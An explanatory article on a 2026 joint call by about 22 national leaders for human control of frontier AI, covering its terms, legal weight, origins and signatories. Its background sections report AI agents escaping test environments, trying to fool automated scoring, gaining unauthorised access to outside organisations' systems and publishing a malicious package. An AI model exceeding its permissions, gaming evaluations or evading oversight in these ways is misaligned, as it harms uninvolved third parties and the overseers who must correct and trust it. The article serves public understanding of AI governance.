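# The 2026 call by 22 nations to keep AI under human control

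## What is the Call, and what does a reader need to know first?

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), hereafter the Call, is a one-page joint statement by national leaders on the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published it on 21 September 2026, the first day of the UN General Assembly's high-level week (United Nations, 2026), when world leaders meet in New York. The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member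 states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

The text of the Call and its first signatures date from 21 September 2026, and Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported on it that day for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. Some accounts place it in October instead. Accounts also differ on the number of countries, because Støre and Stubb left the statement open for others to endorse. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, gave 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Four days later, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), an article in the Turkish-language magazine Perspektif, gave 26 countries. The familiar figure of 22 nations comes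 from press reports in between. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the French presidency published on 9 November, is a different document with a similar name.

### The vocabulary

Støre and Stubb define none of their technical terms, and several of them can bear more than one meaning.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and explaining a chemical reaction, whereas a spam filter does only one. The set of frontier models changes within months. Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026. UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, reported that Anthropic kept it from the public and gave access to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions, and that the model might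 be able to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. The skill came with better general reasoning, which is one reason why developers cannot infer a model's dangers from its intended purpose alone.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before users get it. To learn whether a model can hack, for example, a tester may give it a target computer on a closed network and watch whether it breaks in. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 with some of the safeguards that protect its released products turned off, according to the company's account as relayed by Perspektif. This is sensible when a tester wants to know the most a model can do, but it makes the test itself hazardous. The systems under test were agents, which are models that use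 software tools and carry out long series of actions towards a goal. They got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The signatories use "serious safety incident" for an event like this, in which an AI system causes grave harm or comes close to it, though legal definitions of the term differ.

Independent evaluation is assessment by people who do not work for the company that built the model. Researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the OpenAI agents' behaviour and published their findings on 26 August. According to Perspektif, they could look at only a limited period, and there was so much data that they could not identify everything the agents had done. They did this work after the attack, but the signatories want outside evaluators involved earlier and given "sufficient access". The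 degree of access matters because an evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product will learn less than one who can read the company's test records or try the model with its safeguards off.

The word "deployment" is ambiguous because the signatories do not specify whether testing must come before internal deployment or only before public release. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model that it has not released to the public, such as having the model write the company's software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, took the narrower meaning and described the request as testing before a model's launch, as most readers probably would. On that reading, a company could run its strongest model among its own staff for months, connected to its own systems, before having to test it. The difference matters in practice because the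 July attack began inside OpenAI, before any release.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model triggers extra duties. Companies already set some for themselves. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, a group of them volunteered to define thresholds for unacceptable danger and to keep risks below them. For example, a company might decide that once a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model without stronger protections. Companies have to test a model to find out whether it has crossed such a threshold. Some rules instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can count these without running tests, but the total is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The Call's signatories would use capability thresholds in a new way, with states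 meeting when a model crossed one. They do not name a threshold or suggest who would decide that a model had crossed it.

Verification means checking that a company or a state is doing what it has promised, without relying on its word alone. Suppose a company announces that it tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons and found nothing alarming. An inspector could verify this by reading the test logs or, better, by repeating the test. Verification between states is more delicate because a government would have to let foreigners examine laboratories and computing centres that it may regard as strategic assets.

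### From a joint statement to a law

The Call is a political statement and creates no legal duty for anyone. This is the weakest of four forms that such a request from governments can take. The stronger forms are a UN General Assembly resolution, a treaty and a domestic law.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has a project on non-binding international agreements, and the chair of its drafting committee set out a provisional definition in June 2026. As Fife (2026) explained it in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, such an agreement is in writing, its participants are states or international organisations, and it "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The drafters chose "as such" carefully, because a non-binding agreement can still matter legally. Some members of the committee pointed out that it may be evidence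 of how states understand a treaty, and it may have binding effects inside a participant's own legal system. It also does not release anyone from the international law that already applies.

The Call is weak even by this standard. Fife reported that the Commission's lead expert on the topic meant the project to cover documents that contain commitments, not every political agreement. It is hard to find a commitment in the Call. The leaders declare that they "must" address the risks, then call on companies, governments and UN members to act. The last two groups include their own governments, but the leaders do not state what a signatory will do or by when. A government that signed and then did nothing would break no obligation and would face only embarrassment, perhaps not much.

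On the day the Call was published, NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He acknowledged that one could ask that, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because frontier research lay with a few companies in a few countries. That is a fair description of why a government would start with the weakest diplomatic step. A joint statement needs no vote or ratification, and leaders can sign it in days. Støre said they would keep promoting the matter during the United Nations high-level week. The general debate, in which leaders address the Assembly in turn, was scheduled to open the morning after the Call came out.

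A General Assembly resolution requires a vote of the whole membership, in which the Charter of the United Nations gives each member one vote. Budgetary questions and recommendations on international peace and security need two thirds of those present and voting, while most other matters need a simple majority. With all 193 members voting, two thirds is 129, nearly five times the 26 countries that had endorsed the Call by 25 September. A resolution gains broader support but not much force, because the Charter empowers the Assembly to "make recommendations" to states, which may decline to follow them. CRIN, a children's rights organisation that publishes a guide to the UN system, says the Assembly's decisions on the UN budget are the one exception and are binding. Some scholars argue that recommendations can become obligations through long practice, but the orthodox view is that they remain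 recommendations.

The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's internal affairs. It approves the budget, divides the cost among the members and, under Article 22 of the Charter, may establish whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary. It could therefore meet part of the Call's third request without a treaty. It could vote to create a new AI body, fund it and instruct it to draft standards or invite states to meetings. But that vote could not give the body a right to enter a laboratory in a country that refused.

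States would need a treaty for that. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, under the principle *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Consent commonly requires a signature and then ratification, often with a parliamentary vote in between, which can take years. One published proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, is for the kind of treaty used in climate diplomacy, in which states first agree on general duties and settle the details in later protocols. Before the Call, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, found in its article *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that no concrete international agreements yet existed on the security risks of advanced AI.

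Treaties place duties on states, which must normally pass or apply domestic laws before a private company has to change anything. Governments can also legislate without waiting for a world treaty, as the European Union did with its AI Act, the best-known example. Norway is outside the EU but plans to make the Act part of Norwegian law. Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator, says the Act sets strict requirements, including risk assessment and human control, for "high-risk" systems in fields such as health, education and justice. In the United States, individual states have moved first. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published less than three weeks before the Call, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws described recent misbehaviour by AI agents as a warning shot.

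A government can also act under laws it already has. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend foreign access to two new frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The directive put a legal obligation on Anthropic, while the Call, though signed by 22 leaders, puts none on anyone. The signatories use the word "mandatory" in their first request, which they address to companies. But a company that promises to test its models can later change its mind, so testing becomes mandatory in the ordinary sense only when a legislature or regulator with authority over the company requires it.

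### Loss of control and misuse

The Call's central sentence is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The worry behind it is loss of human control, in which an AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it did not intend and cannot reliably stop or correct, even if nobody involved wishes any harm. This is easily confused with the more familiar worry about deliberate misuse, in which people such as criminals or hostile states use AI to cause harm they intend. *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a Norwegian government speech on international AI cooperation, gives the example of organised fraud, with losses from AI-enhanced scams in Japan reaching record levels in 2025.

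The July attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that an agent under test had "escaped" a secure area. No person had chosen Hugging Face as the target. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI regained control by halting the tests after a security alert. People who warn of loss of control are worried about a more capable system that its makers could not halt. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an earlier appeal for international limits on AI, said that many experts expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult in the coming years. Five days before the 2026 Call, Støre drew a comparison with the arms industry in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said the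 government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced.

The two dangers require different precautions. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to some 40 firms makes misuse harder because fewer people have access to the model. It offers much less protection against a model that misbehaves while its own developer is using it. Protection against that depends on testing, containment and the ability to shut the system down. Some threats can involve both dangers. In an interview that Perspektif cites, Stubb named the development of biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents, and lethal attacks with AI-guided weapons. A criminal might use an AI agent to launch a cyberattack, and the agent might then attack targets that the criminal never chose.

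## What led to the Call?

The leaders gave two recent developments as their reasons to act. In the text on the Finnish president's website, they wrote that capable AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They added that leading scientists and executives were warning that AI could develop faster than people learn to manage its risks. They named no incident, company or person, but the evidence for both claims is public, and most of it came out in the two months before 21 September.

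### The incidents

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did during a test. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had reached the computer systems of three outside organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

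All three models were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player must break into a computer prepared by the organisers and retrieve something hidden there. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. The models accessed real organisations' computers and treated them as part of the exercise.

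One model got into a production database, which an organisation uses for its actual business. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen or exposed sensitive information. Xinhua relayed that the models had used common weaknesses, such as weak passwords, and no previously unknown software flaws. This suggests that the intrusions did not take exceptional skill, which is only partly reassuring, because weak passwords are widespread and two of the three organisations did not know that a model had been in their systems until Anthropic told them.

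The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) fairly describes the result, but it is less clear that the models bypassed any safeguard. According to Anthropic, people had left the test environments open by mistake. Alspach wrote that the models "managed to escape" environments that were supposed to be isolated, which suggests they defeated a barrier. The difference matters for interpreting the Call, because a model that breaks out of a closed test is evidence of a different problem from one that uses access left open by mistake and then behaves badly outside the test.

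Anthropic's first search had also missed a set of transcripts, which its staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside system. Anthropic had therefore not noticed the intrusion for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes the wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

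No human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so using a model was reasonable. But Anthropic was relying on its own model to check the conduct of its own models, and an earlier automated search had already missed a case. The fourth incident was discovered only because Anthropic was preparing material for an outsider. This partly supports the signatories' demand for independent evaluation, though one episode is not enough to show how much outsiders would generally find.

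On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a further case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection cannot explain these actions. The case is therefore a clearer example of a model exceeding its permissions than the incidents Anthropic found in its own records.

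*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic dated 31 August, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems of alignment, or what the models were disposed to do. The first alignment problem was motivated reasoning, which in a person means accepting a conclusion because it is convenient. For a model trying to finish a hacking task, the convenient conclusion would be that the next computer is still part of the exercise. The second was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, its reports on the testing of new models, so it knew about them before it learned of the incidents.

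The leaders' sentence is accurate. OpenAI's July incident best matches "circumventing testing safeguards", since its agents got out of a secure area. Anthropic's four incidents are good evidence of unauthorised access. They also involved exploiting vulnerabilities, though the three it reported in July involved ordinary ones. But a reader could easily take the sentence to describe products that people use every day. In all of Anthropic's cases, and in the British one, testers ran the models without the cyber safeguards that come with the released versions. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence about what happens inside companies and testing institutes than about what an ordinary customer's chatbot will do.

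### The warnings

These disclosures were only part of what led to the Call. The leaders' statement came two months after OpenAI's announcement, and Støre said he started telephoning other governments because of what the heads of AI companies had been saying. In an interview with the Norwegian news agency NTB, carried by Digi.no on 16 September, he said he found it very thought-provoking that the leaders of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms.

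He meant Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. All three had recently spoken out about the pace of AI development. Amodei argued that it had to slow down, and Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported that Altman fully supported him. More than 1,000 people working on AI in the United States had signed an appeal with the same aim.

The starkest warning came from Evan Hubinger, a researcher who leads a team at Anthropic. In the week before the NTB interview, he wrote on the social network X that "we" really do believe AI could wipe out all humans. He personally thought it more than 10 per cent likely to happen within the next decade. The second claim is much stronger, because someone can accept that extinction is possible but think it far less likely. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a probability, so Hubinger's figure is a considered guess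 by someone close to the work. It is notable mainly because senior staff in few industries publicly describe their own product as this dangerous.

Some people think prophecies of doom benefit AI companies, and NRK's report on the Call linked to an article with a headline about that view. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors. Strict rules could also suit large firms that can afford to comply with them. But a commercial motive for a warning does not make it false, and the July and August incidents happened regardless of anyone's opinion about the future. Those incidents give less support to Hubinger's number, because four intrusions with no known lasting harm are a long way from extinction.

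The executives had been asking governments for rules before September. At a closed-door lunch during the June G7 summit in Évian, France, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that Canada was in favour and that nothing binding came of it. The proposal came within days of the US order, described by RUSI, that cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, so the other governments at the summit had a recent example of what American leadership could involve. By mid-September, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), the companies had also privately discussed a new safety body of their own while their leaders publicly called for slower development.

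Støre and Stubb used the warnings without adopting what the people giving them had asked for. The Call contains no request for a slowdown and no mention of extinction. Its sentence about scientists and executives is mild enough that Hubinger, Amodei and many people who think them alarmist could agree with it. Stubb was explicit about this choice, saying in the Norwegian version of his remarks that people could compete, cooperate or slow the development of AI, and that he preferred cooperation. (In the Finnish version from the President of the Republic of Finland, the last option is to withdraw.) Støre came closer to the executives when he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. That would require a slowdown only if people were already losing control, and he did not say who would judge whether they were.

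This was probably necessary to win broad support. The leaders wrote in the same text that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. Several of the governments that Støre and Stubb wanted on board were still trying to get the technology, so they had less reason to want a pause than a leading AI company did.

### From a dinner to a joint statement

The idea of a joint appeal came up about a week before publication, at a dinner where European leaders met to discuss the Arctic in Rovaniemi, northern Finland. According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), another NTB report, Støre and Stubb agreed there to lead the effort.

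Little of this was visible in Norway at first. In a speech to his party's national conference on 15 September, Støre discussed AI in schools and argued that children should not let it do their thinking for them. His comparison with arms makers who admit to losing control appeared in an interview the next morning. He also said in the interview that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and ready to discuss the matter at the UN the following week. He did not mention a joint statement, although he and Stubb had already agreed to make one.

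The arms comparison helps explain Støre's reasoning, since governments already license and inspect weapons manufacturers and so have the means to intervene. But "We would have stepped in" is true only of a company that Norwegian law can reach. Støre stressed that the companies in question were large American ones, so all he could do was make phone calls.

NTB described a hectic week of calls to countries around the world to gather as much support as possible for the UN high-level week. Støre also spoke to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. Støre said Guterres welcomed the initiative and would probably make the subject one of the main points of his speech to the Assembly. Guterres already saw uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks facing humanity, along with the climate crisis and inequality, according to the Finnish announcement.

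On Sunday 20 September Støre travelled to Canada to talk to Prime Minister Mark Carney about the initiative, and Carney's name was on the Call the next day. The two leaders also had much other business. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint statement by Prime Minister Carney and Prime Minister of Norway* (2026) opens with defence and the Arctic, including Canada's decision to join a German-Norwegian submarine programme, and lists "emerging technologies" among the fields where the two countries were working more closely. This existing cooperation must have helped Norway get Canada's signature.

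Carney also met the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that Sunday, on the French islands of Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon off the Canadian coast. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2026) records that the two men built on their discussions at the June G7 summit. They said that Canada, France and other leading AI nations had to collaborate, and they agreed to continue talking in New York. None of this amounted to endorsing the Norwegian and Finnish text, and Macron was not among the first signatories.

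Støre's comments to NTB suggest one explanation for that absence. He said that the G7, which France was chairing, was working on ideas for taking the matter further, and that an agreement there would include the United States. If Macron had a plan for a group that included the United States, he had a reason not to join a statement that left it out. This is an inference, since Støre did not give it as the reason.

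The Call came out on the afternoon of Monday 21 September, European time, with the names of 22 leaders. Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission a day later, so recruitment was still going on after the launch. Some 20 governments had only a week to agree on the text, which probably partly explains why it is so short and general. Støre, who helped write the Call, described it to NTB in slightly different terms from the final wording. He said that companies should have internal inspection and be able to stop, and warn of, developments that might be dangerous. The published text calls for independent evaluation instead of internal inspection, which is a tougher demand, but it does not mention being able to stop.

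NTB asked Støre how likely such a measure was to succeed when leaders such as Donald Trump had rejected the need for more regulation. He replied that new challenges of this kind are never easy, but that one cannot start by giving up.

### The experts who asked first

Scientists, former politicians and campaigners had launched a similar appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in September 2025, during the previous session of the General Assembly, its 80th. The *Global Call* defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

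The appeal launched with more than 200 signatories, including 10 Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state, according to *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The organisers later counted more than 300 prominent individuals and over 90 organisations. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, signed it, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. Senior people at AI companies also signed, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Other signatories included several well-known Chinese researchers, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

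The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the Red Lines appeal in September 2025, and most of the politicians who did had left high office. A year later, Amodei and Altman were publicly warning about the speed of their own industry, and 22 serving leaders had signed the Call. No AI executive signed the Call, and the leaders did not endorse the executives' request to slow down. But a government official could have dismissed the Red Lines appeal as the view of academics and retired statesmen, and the Call was much harder to dismiss that way.

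The evidence had also improved. The 2025 text said that some advanced systems had "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior", a vague claim that a sceptic could attribute to artificial experiments. In 2026, the leaders could cite intrusions into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

The experts had asked for much more than the Call delivered, including prohibitions, enforcement and a deadline. The leaders asked UN members to "explore" creating an institution, but they prohibited nothing and set no date, even though the experts' deadline was only a little over three months away when the Call came out. The campaigners had argued that red lines were feasible because they were the least that even rival governments could accept. Judging by the Call, a group of mostly friendly governments could agree on even less than that within a week.

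The experts could be bolder, partly because they did not have to carry out what they proposed. The campaign did not endorse any particular red line and gave only examples, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI or on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure by hacking. It left the hardest part, defining the red lines, to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Transformer pointed to an earlier, more specific statement, with many of the same signatories, that called for bans on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately underperform in tests.

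Serving leaders have powers that the 2025 signatories lacked. They can instruct their diplomats to propose a resolution, put a bill before parliament or pay for a testing institute. Opponents and journalists at home can also question them about what they signed. A week after the launch, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reported that experts considered the Call toothless, and quoted Professor Morten Goodwin's judgement that it had no real power. The document itself has none, but the leaders who signed it could do much of what they ask for in their own countries without anyone else's permission.

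They could do far less about American opposition, which the experts had also faced. In 2025 Transformer judged the Red Lines appeal unlikely to change much in practice, largely because of that opposition. It cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which said that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations", and Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted Congress to counter excessive foreign regulation. Støre acknowledged to NTB that progress would depend heavily on what the United States and China did, though he believed there was deep unease in both countries too about AI's destructive potential.

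## What exactly does the text ask for, and who signed it?

Without the signatures, the Call is about 240 words long, and the requests take up just over a third of it. The word "must" appears four times, always before the requests begin. Industry, governments and society "must act now", the leaders "must address these risks", AI "must remain" under human control, and its makers and users must respect international law. The requests use softer verbs. The leaders "call for" companies to "develop" safety protocols, governments to "coordinate" common standards, and UN members to "explore" creating an institution.

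Press coverage often made the statement sound firmer than it is. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, said the leaders "urged binding safety measures". The headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) says they are seeking a UN-backed body, although a picture caption in the same article calls the institution only "possible". In the Wall Street Journal, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reported that Støre and Stubb had suggested a "global supervisory regime". Each description has some basis in the text, but the signatories endorsed less than any of them implies.

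### The request to companies

The leaders ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". A safety protocol is presumably a written procedure that a company follows when it builds and releases a model. The word "mandatory" is odd here, because companies are asked to develop these protocols themselves and only a law can compel them to test.

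This may mean that a company should set an internal rule that its staff cannot release a model until certain tests are complete, which fits the grammar. Alternatively, the leaders may want governments to pass testing laws and have put that request under the wrong heading. AFP's word "binding" fits this second reading. So does a launch-day comment by Micaelsen, the Norwegian minister, who said that AI needs stronger regulation, according to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen.

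Yet the leaders do not ask any government to pass a law, and the only law they mention is international law. In the same NRK report, Støre spoke of setting clear expectations that technology companies take responsibility, which sounds voluntary. The ambiguity was probably useful because it let both governments planning a testing law and those that preferred to rely on company pledges sign the sentence.

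The leaders also say that companies should give "qualified evaluators" enough access to assess the risks, but they do not specify who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or the access is enough. By default the company decides both, because it owns the model and controls access to it. The Finnish president's announcement lists independent auditing alongside evaluation, but the English text of the Call includes only evaluation. Auditing would add a check on whether a company has followed its own procedures to the evaluators' examination of the model.

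A larger gap is that the leaders do not ask companies to hold back a model that fails a test. A company would meet the leaders' requests even if it tested a model, let outsiders confirm that it was dangerous, published the results and then immediately released it.

### The requests to governments and UN members

The leaders ask governments and regional organisations, such as the European Union, to "further develop and coordinate" common standards. The word "further" implies that some standards already exist. The same request asks governments to "ensure" that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". "Ensure" is the strongest verb in the numbered part of the text because it asks for a result, not just discussion. But the leaders give this task to every government at once and name nobody to pay for it, so no particular government would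 have failed if Kenya or Moldova still had no access to trusted evaluation in five years.

The leaders ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and to "explore creating an international institution". A study would satisfy the second request, even if it recommended against creating one. A government that dislikes new agencies can emphasise the first. The leaders also outline only modest powers for the institution. It would "enable" verification, which might mean only publishing methods for others to use, and "convene" states, which means bringing them to a meeting without deciding anything for them. The leaders do not mention inspecting laboratories, licensing models or ordering a company to stop.

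Stubb went much further in the Finnish announcement, where he encouraged UN members to take action to create international bodies with these powers rather than only explore the idea.

Norwegian readers got an even stronger version, apparently by mistake. In the summary by the news agency NTB, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen printed at the launch and Eriksen reprinted a week later, the institution could summon states that cross the limits set for them, which suggests a tribunal. The English text suggests an emergency meeting instead. It refers to convening states "when capability thresholds are crossed", which happens when an AI model reaches a certain level of ability, even if no state has done anything wrong.

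The leaders also "welcome the recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technologies without naming any, and no signatory appears to have done so since. Candidates include the G7 summit in Évian, a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI, and a Chinese proposal for a new international organisation, all covered in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the US think tank Brookings. The leaders may have been deliberately vague, because naming only some of these could have looked like taking a side between Washington and Beijing.

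Signatories to such documents often welcome related international efforts. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 governments and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. Computer Weekly reported that they too had welcomed "relevant international efforts".

### What "direction, oversight and control" could mean

The Call's central sentence uses three similar nouns that can describe different things. Direction is choosing the goals an AI system works towards. Stubb's image of people in the driver's seat is mostly about direction. Oversight is being able to see what the system is doing and judge it. Control, in the narrow sense, is being able to stop or correct the system when it does something wrong.

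People can have one of these abilities without the others. Anthropic's testers directed the model that entered an outside system in January 2026, since they gave it its task, but oversight failed because nobody noticed the intrusion until August. In July, OpenAI's agents departed from what their testers intended, but OpenAI could still halt them. A company would need all three abilities to satisfy the sentence, and the leaders offer no way to measure any of them.

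The text also leaves unclear who should control what. The leaders earlier say they want to "strengthen" oversight, which there seems to mean governments supervising the industry. Støre's comparison with arms makers combines this meaning with control of the technology itself, because the makers lose control of their product and the government then takes control of the makers.

The word "human" also leaves open which people should have control. A model that obeys three executives, or a dictator, is under human control. The Finnish announcement describes the aim as keeping the most advanced models under the control of humankind, which is a more demanding standard because it raises the question of who acts on everyone else's behalf.

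Saying that AI must "remain" under control assumes that it is under control now. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI development, disagrees. Three days after the launch, he wrote in *Statement* (2026) that the companies "have already lost control of their products". The summer's incidents partly support him, since several models did things that nobody had authorised, and "remain" is slightly too reassuring. But "already lost" goes too far, because it suggests something more permanent, and OpenAI could still switch its agents off.

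### Why the leaders paired control with access

The leaders mention access twice. They say oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI, such as better medicine or public services. Their request to governments is about access to the means of judging whether a model is safe. They do not ask any company or country to share its models.

Strict controls on AI could leave the most capable models with the few firms and countries that already have them. The US order to Anthropic in June had made that worry concrete. The leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan could more easily sign a statement on control if it also recognised this concern.

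China had paired the same two ideas three years earlier. Courthouse News reported that its vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said at Bletchley Park that AI should always remain under human control and that every country, whatever its size or strength, had a right to use it. The wording of the Call's central sentence was therefore probably not an obstacle for China.

### What the leaders left out

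The text does not call for a pause, which is a little surprising because the leaders cite warnings about "the pace of development". The next day, Guterres called more directly for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders, according to Aguirre.

The leaders set no deadline and no date for a follow-up meeting, and they made no official responsible for reporting on progress. It is therefore hard to say when the Call would have failed, because UN members still exploring an institution in 2030 would technically be doing what the leaders asked.

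The leaders don't define their capability thresholds, either with a number or with a list of abilities. The Call has even less detail than the statement from the Seoul summit more than two years earlier, in May 2024, when 27 nations and the EU agreed to develop shared criteria for dangerous models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes a list of considerations, including a model's capabilities and tendencies, its safeguards and the larger system it might be built into. The article also notes that the Seoul statement lacked specificity.

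The leaders set aside no money and propose no penalties. Providing access to expertise requires money to train evaluators and pay for the computers that run the tests. A joint statement cannot impose fines, but the leaders could have called for penalties in national law.

The 2026 Call is also vague about the harms its signatories fear. It refers only to "serious risks to safety and security" and to the recent intrusions, whereas the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) named engineered pandemics, large-scale disinformation, systematic human rights abuses and loss of human control, among others. The vague wording probably made it easier for governments with different fears to agree, but a company cannot learn from the text which dangers it should test for.

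The text also omits military AI, even though Stubb mentioned AI-guided weapons in an interview. The sentence on international law may cover it indirectly, because that law includes the rules of war. The leaders may also have left it out because diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere. Aguirre's institute reported on 28 September that ministers and UN officials at a New York forum cosponsored by six governments had urged states to start negotiations in November on a binding agreement on such weapons. But that agreement would not cover every military use of a frontier model. The leaders ask only companies for testing, so their request would not apply to a defence ministry that built or modified a model for itself.

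### Who signed

The version that the President of Finland published on 21 September carries the names of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 national leaders and ministers from 20 countries. Finland has two names on the list, President Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo.

The later figures are harder to reconcile. On 22 September Stanciuc, working from a version that the Dutch government had released, gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. One country may have joined overnight, or someone may have counted the 21 national signatories as 21 countries, although two were from Finland. By 24 September, reports gave 22 countries, the number Aguirre's institute also used. That list added Austria, France, Luxembourg and Romania to the original 20 but omitted Bahrain and Denmark.

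Perspektif reported 26 countries on 25 September, possibly because of a similar confusion. Adding four new names to the original 22 makes 26, but these would represent only 24 countries and the Commission.

| Region | Signatories on 21 September | Added in reports by 24 September |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark*, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain; European Commission | Austria, France, Luxembourg, Romania |
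| Türkiye and the Gulf | Bahrain*, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | none |
| Central Asia, South-East Asia and Oceania | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore | none |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | none |
| North America | Canada | none |

\* Missing from the list of 22 countries reported by 24 September.

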